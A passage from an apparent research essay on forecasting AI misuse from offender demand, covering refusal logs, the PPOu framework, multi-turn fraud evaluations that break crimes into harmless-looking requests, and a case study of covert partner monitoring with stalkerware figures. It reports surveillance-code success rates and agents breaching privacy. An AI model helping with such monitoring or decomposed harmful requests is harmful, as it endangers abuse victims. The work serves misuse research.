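| Prices | Which step is scarce, and what keen buyers will pay | Asking prices may never lead to a sale, and a high price may reflect few sellers rather than many buyers |
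| Paid requests | Exactly what people want | Platform rules discourage frank requests, and nobody requests what is free to download |
| Search volume | Interest among people who never pay or post | News stories cause spikes, and victims and researchers search for the same words |
| Forum posts | What offenders find difficult | Sellers exaggerate, and people with a method that works may keep quiet |
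| Surveys | Behaviour that leaves no public record | People lie, forget or misunderstand the question |
| App revenue | Whether people pay, and keep paying | Free use is invisible |
| Refused AI requests | What people try to do with AI, including failed attempts | Testers and journalists also trigger refusals, and people who expect a refusal go elsewhere |

Most of these records reflect both what people want and what they can get. Clarke notes that many American supermarkets sell cigarettes from a separate booth, so shoplifting records understate how much thieves want them. Platform rules likewise make requests understate demand, as with the Civitai bounties that Ghosh and colleagues counted.

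Someone has to read forum posts as well as count them, because mentions of AI on criminal forums rose steeply after ChatGPT came out, even though few members got much use from it at first.

Refused requests could be the best early indicator because they record failed attempts, which reflect unmet demand better than sales do, but they are easy to misread. If an AI company refuses 1,000 requests for fake nudes in March and 2,000 in April, the number of people asking may have doubled, but the company may also have gained users or tightened its filter, or the same people may have reworded their requests and tried again. To separate these explanations, the company would have to count accounts instead of requests, divide by the number of active users and run the April filter on a sample of March requests. Outsiders can't do this unless the company shares its data. Even with that data, they would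 miss anyone who uses a downloaded model with no filter.

### Cost, privacy and the risk of advertising a misuse

Good evidence of demand can be slow and expensive to collect. Between 1999 and 2002, two police forces tried Sutton's approach of reducing theft by disrupting the sale of stolen goods. The Home Office's *Targeting the markets for stolen goods* reports that one of them did not have a full picture of local dealers until 16 months into the project, when it appointed a full-time inspector to run the work. A researcher interviewed offenders, who talked willingly until the police began visible enforcement. They then became suspicious, and the interviews had to stop. Forecasters should therefore talk to offenders before a crackdown and keep that work separate from policing.

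More data would not have solved every problem. The same project tried to find out whether thieves used taxis by comparing taxi records with burglary times, but there were too many trips, and victims often did not know when the burglary had happened. It is cheaper to begin with published prices and existing surveys, and to pay for new research only if the answer would change the forecast.

Records of demand can also expose victims. A request for a fake nude often names the person or includes her photograph, so a forecaster who stores the request holds material that could harm her again. Counts by month and type of request are usually enough for a forecast. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI harms, includes only summaries of the posts so that readers cannot search for the originals. Forecasters could summarize requests in the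 same way, after removing names and other identifying details.

Research can also increase the misuse it measures. Clarke suspects that news stories about how easy it was to get cash out of new ticket machines on the London Underground contributed to the thefts. He also cites a study in which police posed as buyers of stolen cars to catch thieves. Car theft nearby seems to have risen because thieves had somewhere new to sell. A researcher who poses as a customer for an illegal service could create the demand she is trying to count.

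A public forecast can give the type of misuse, its estimated size and its probability without naming sellers or explaining how their tools work. The forecaster can pass those details privately to the police, a platform or a payment company. If even the type of misuse is too obscure to publicise safely, someone independent can hold the dated forecast until the deadline, so that forecasters can't publish only their successes.

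### Where demand fits into tests of AI systems

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides research on the misuse of an AI system into three stages. Researchers first test plausibility, meaning whether the system can do the harmful task even once. They then test performance, including how reliably, easily and cheaply it does the task compared with offenders' existing tools. Finally, they study observed use, meaning whether people actually use the system that way. The framework addresses how likely a misuse is and leaves its severity to other research, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

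Someone first has to choose which misuses to test. Goldstein and Sastry call this Stage 0 and suggest asking experts, studying misuse of earlier technologies, reviewing lists of risks, following policymakers' concerns and looking for weak points in important systems. They do not suggest measuring what people already buy or request, though studying earlier misuse comes close. They acknowledge that their framework can reduce uncertainty only about misuses that somebody has thought of. Searching for existing demand would make Stage 0 depend less on what experts find alarming.

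Demand is also useful in the later stages. It shows which existing tool the AI system has to beat in a performance test, and where investigators should look for real use. Goldstein and Sastry describe how American officials in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. The threat that emerged instead was criminals who used encryption to hide from the police. Criminals already wanted to hide, so an analyst who had asked who wanted encryption might have thought of them.

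For systems that do not exist yet, Goldstein and Sastry suggest forecasts based on expert judgement, but the record they cite is poor. A review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers found that in most of the papers, fewer than half of the forecasts succeeded.

The UK AI Security Institute has applied its capability-based procedure to fraud. Its researchers worked with police and policy experts to build tests based on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft, described in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026). They broke each crime into a series of harmless-looking requests, as an offender might. MLex (2026) reports that they ran 20,000 evaluations on 14 language models and concluded that the models posed about the same risk as a basic internet search. The tests did not include AI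 agents.

That result seems to conflict with the interviews in which insiders described language models as widespread in scam compounds, probably because a comparison with internet search mostly measures how much information a model adds. Scammers in the compounds already know how to defraud people, and they use the models to save labour on translation and conversation. A tester who had first asked which step took the most work would have measured the hours saved per victim.

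The institute also analyses anonymised records of how people use AI and plans to test consumer apps built on AI models. Both could supply evidence of demand. The app tests are especially relevant because nudify services are such apps, and testing only the underlying model could miss them.

Rowe and colleagues collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described AI harms, and sorted these into 12 categories. This method can find harms that experts did not list. For example, complaints about AI agents breaching people's privacy and security grew steadily, and some users grieved when a company discontinued their AI companion.

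The researchers checked 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. Their accuracy figures imply that 15 of the selected posts did not describe an AI harm and that one of the rejected posts did. The model rejected about 5.1 million posts, so at that error rate it would have missed roughly 100,000. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single post, and a steady error rate would not distort the trend much.

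Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The more serious limit for forecasting is that most of these posts come from people who are worried about a harm or have already experienced it, while offenders rarely describe what they want to do. Reddit is therefore more useful for scoring old forecasts and finding overlooked misuses than for predicting new ones.

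### An example: covert monitoring of a partner

Some people want to secretly track where a partner or former partner is and who they talk to. Current and former partners need separate estimates because current partners often share a home, devices and passwords with the person they monitor, while former partners usually have less access and may not know where the person now lives.

The most direct measure is the number of phones with stalkerware, software that secretly sends a phone's location, messages and calls to someone else. Kaspersky, which sells security software, found it on the phones of 40,386 users in 2018 and 67,500 in 2019, according to *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020). The count fell to 32,694 in 2021 and 29,312 in 2022, according to Kaspersky's *Digital violence through stalkerware showing little sign of slowing* (2023). Security MEA gives 31,031 for 2023.

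The latest figure, from Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026), is over 34,000 affected users for "2024-2025". That is higher than the 2023 figure, but it probably covers more than a year. Digital Terminal's *India Records Highest Tech-Enabled Abuse Burden in APAC, Says Kaspersky* divides the Indian total of 2,370 devices into 2,148 in 2024 and 264 in early 2025, with some devices apparently counted in both. If the global total divides the same way, about 31,000 users were affected in 2024, nearly the same number as in 2023.

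These counts cover only phones that run Kaspersky's software, so they depend on who its customers are. The Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Report shows stalkerware is not declining* cites Kaspersky's rival Avast, which found that the risk of encountering stalkerware had risen by 239% in three years, while Kaspersky saw a downward trend. Counts of spyware in general are no substitute for counts of stalkerware. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans by the security firm iVerify, but about three quarters of the infections iVerify detected came from criminals' attack kits, and many were used to steal passwords and cryptocurrency.

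Demand for monitoring is much wider than demand for stalkerware. Williams (2026), in *Violence against women*, reports that 10% of Italians in a Kaspersky survey said they had used apps or software to track another person's location or digital activity. Some were probably parents tracking their children. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online shops that found over 2,000 devices suitable for spying on a partner, many openly advertised for that purpose.

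*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes the best evidence about the limiting step, a German survey of 175 professionals at women's shelters and counselling services. They estimated that about half of the women who had come to them in the previous four weeks had faced abuse involving technology. Most often the abuser had signed in to the woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to his own computer. Trackers and stalkerware were far less common. Staff interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer, but the estimates suggest that many abusers close to the victim already have access. The remaining obstacles are the time it takes to read everything and the fear that she will find out.

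Former partners are more likely to lack information. Kaspersky found services on dark web forums that offer to find and expose someone's personal details for $50 to $4,000. The range is too wide to give a typical price, but some people evidently expect to be paid for the search.

A capability-based forecaster might start with software. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 64.7% on 17 requests to write surveillance code, equivalent to 11 successes. That matters little for partner monitoring as long as people can buy a finished product. Homemade software would matter more if many more sellers went to prison, but prosecutions are rare. Lee (2026), in *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea*, calls one American conviction of a seller an unusual legal victory.

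AI agents are a bigger change, because they can read and summarise large amounts of personal data. Take two invented cases, both with an elasticity of 0.5. For a current partner, monitoring costs the equivalent of $100, of which $20 is time spent reading and $80 is the fear of discovery. If AI cuts the $20 to $1, the number of current partners who monitor rises by about 11%. For a former partner, $50 of the $100 goes on finding information. If AI cuts that to $1, the number rises by about 40%. AI should therefore cause a larger percentage increase in offenders among former partners, though there may be fewer offenders in that group to begin with.

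About half of the women who already seek help have faced abuse involving technology, so saturation limits how much that share can rise. Substitution will also be common, because an abuser who used to read messages himself may hand the task to an AI agent. The number of victims would then stay the same while the monitoring became more thorough, just as students who already cheated now cheat more often.

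Two forecasts follow, both made in December 2026 and due by 31 December 2028:

- There is a 25% chance that a survey of at least 100 professionals like those in Germany will find that abusers used AI to search, summarise or gather information about the woman in 5% or more of recent cases involving technology. The forecast is void if nobody asks the question.
- There is a 90% chance that Kaspersky's count of users affected by stalkerware in 2027 will be below 62,000, about twice the figure for 2023. It is void if Kaspersky does not publish a comparable count.

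The first probability comes from a chain of guesses. Suppose that by 2028 40% of these abusers regularly use an AI assistant, a fifth of those turn it on the victim, and staff learn of a third of such cases. Then

0.4 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7% of cases would show up in the survey. One of the guesses would have to be almost twice as high to reach 5%, which is quite possible. The second probability rests on Kaspersky's history. Its count exceeded 62,000 in one of the six years with a figure or estimate, but every count since 2021 has been close to 30,000.

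The first forecast would get a Brier score of 0.56 if the survey result were 5% or more, and 0.06 if it were lower. A low result could mean that staff had missed the use of AI, so the researchers should compare it with AI companies' records of accounts banned for monitoring other people. If Kaspersky's count doubled, the judgement that software was not the limiting step would probably be wrong, and the capability-based forecaster would deserve the credit. If monitoring by current partners grew faster than monitoring by former partners, the cost estimates would be wrong.

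The survey should question staff rather than contact victims on their phones, because an abuser who monitors the phone might see the answers. *Digital abuse by partners and family members* similarly advises women who find an unknown device linked to their accounts to plan for their safety before removing it.
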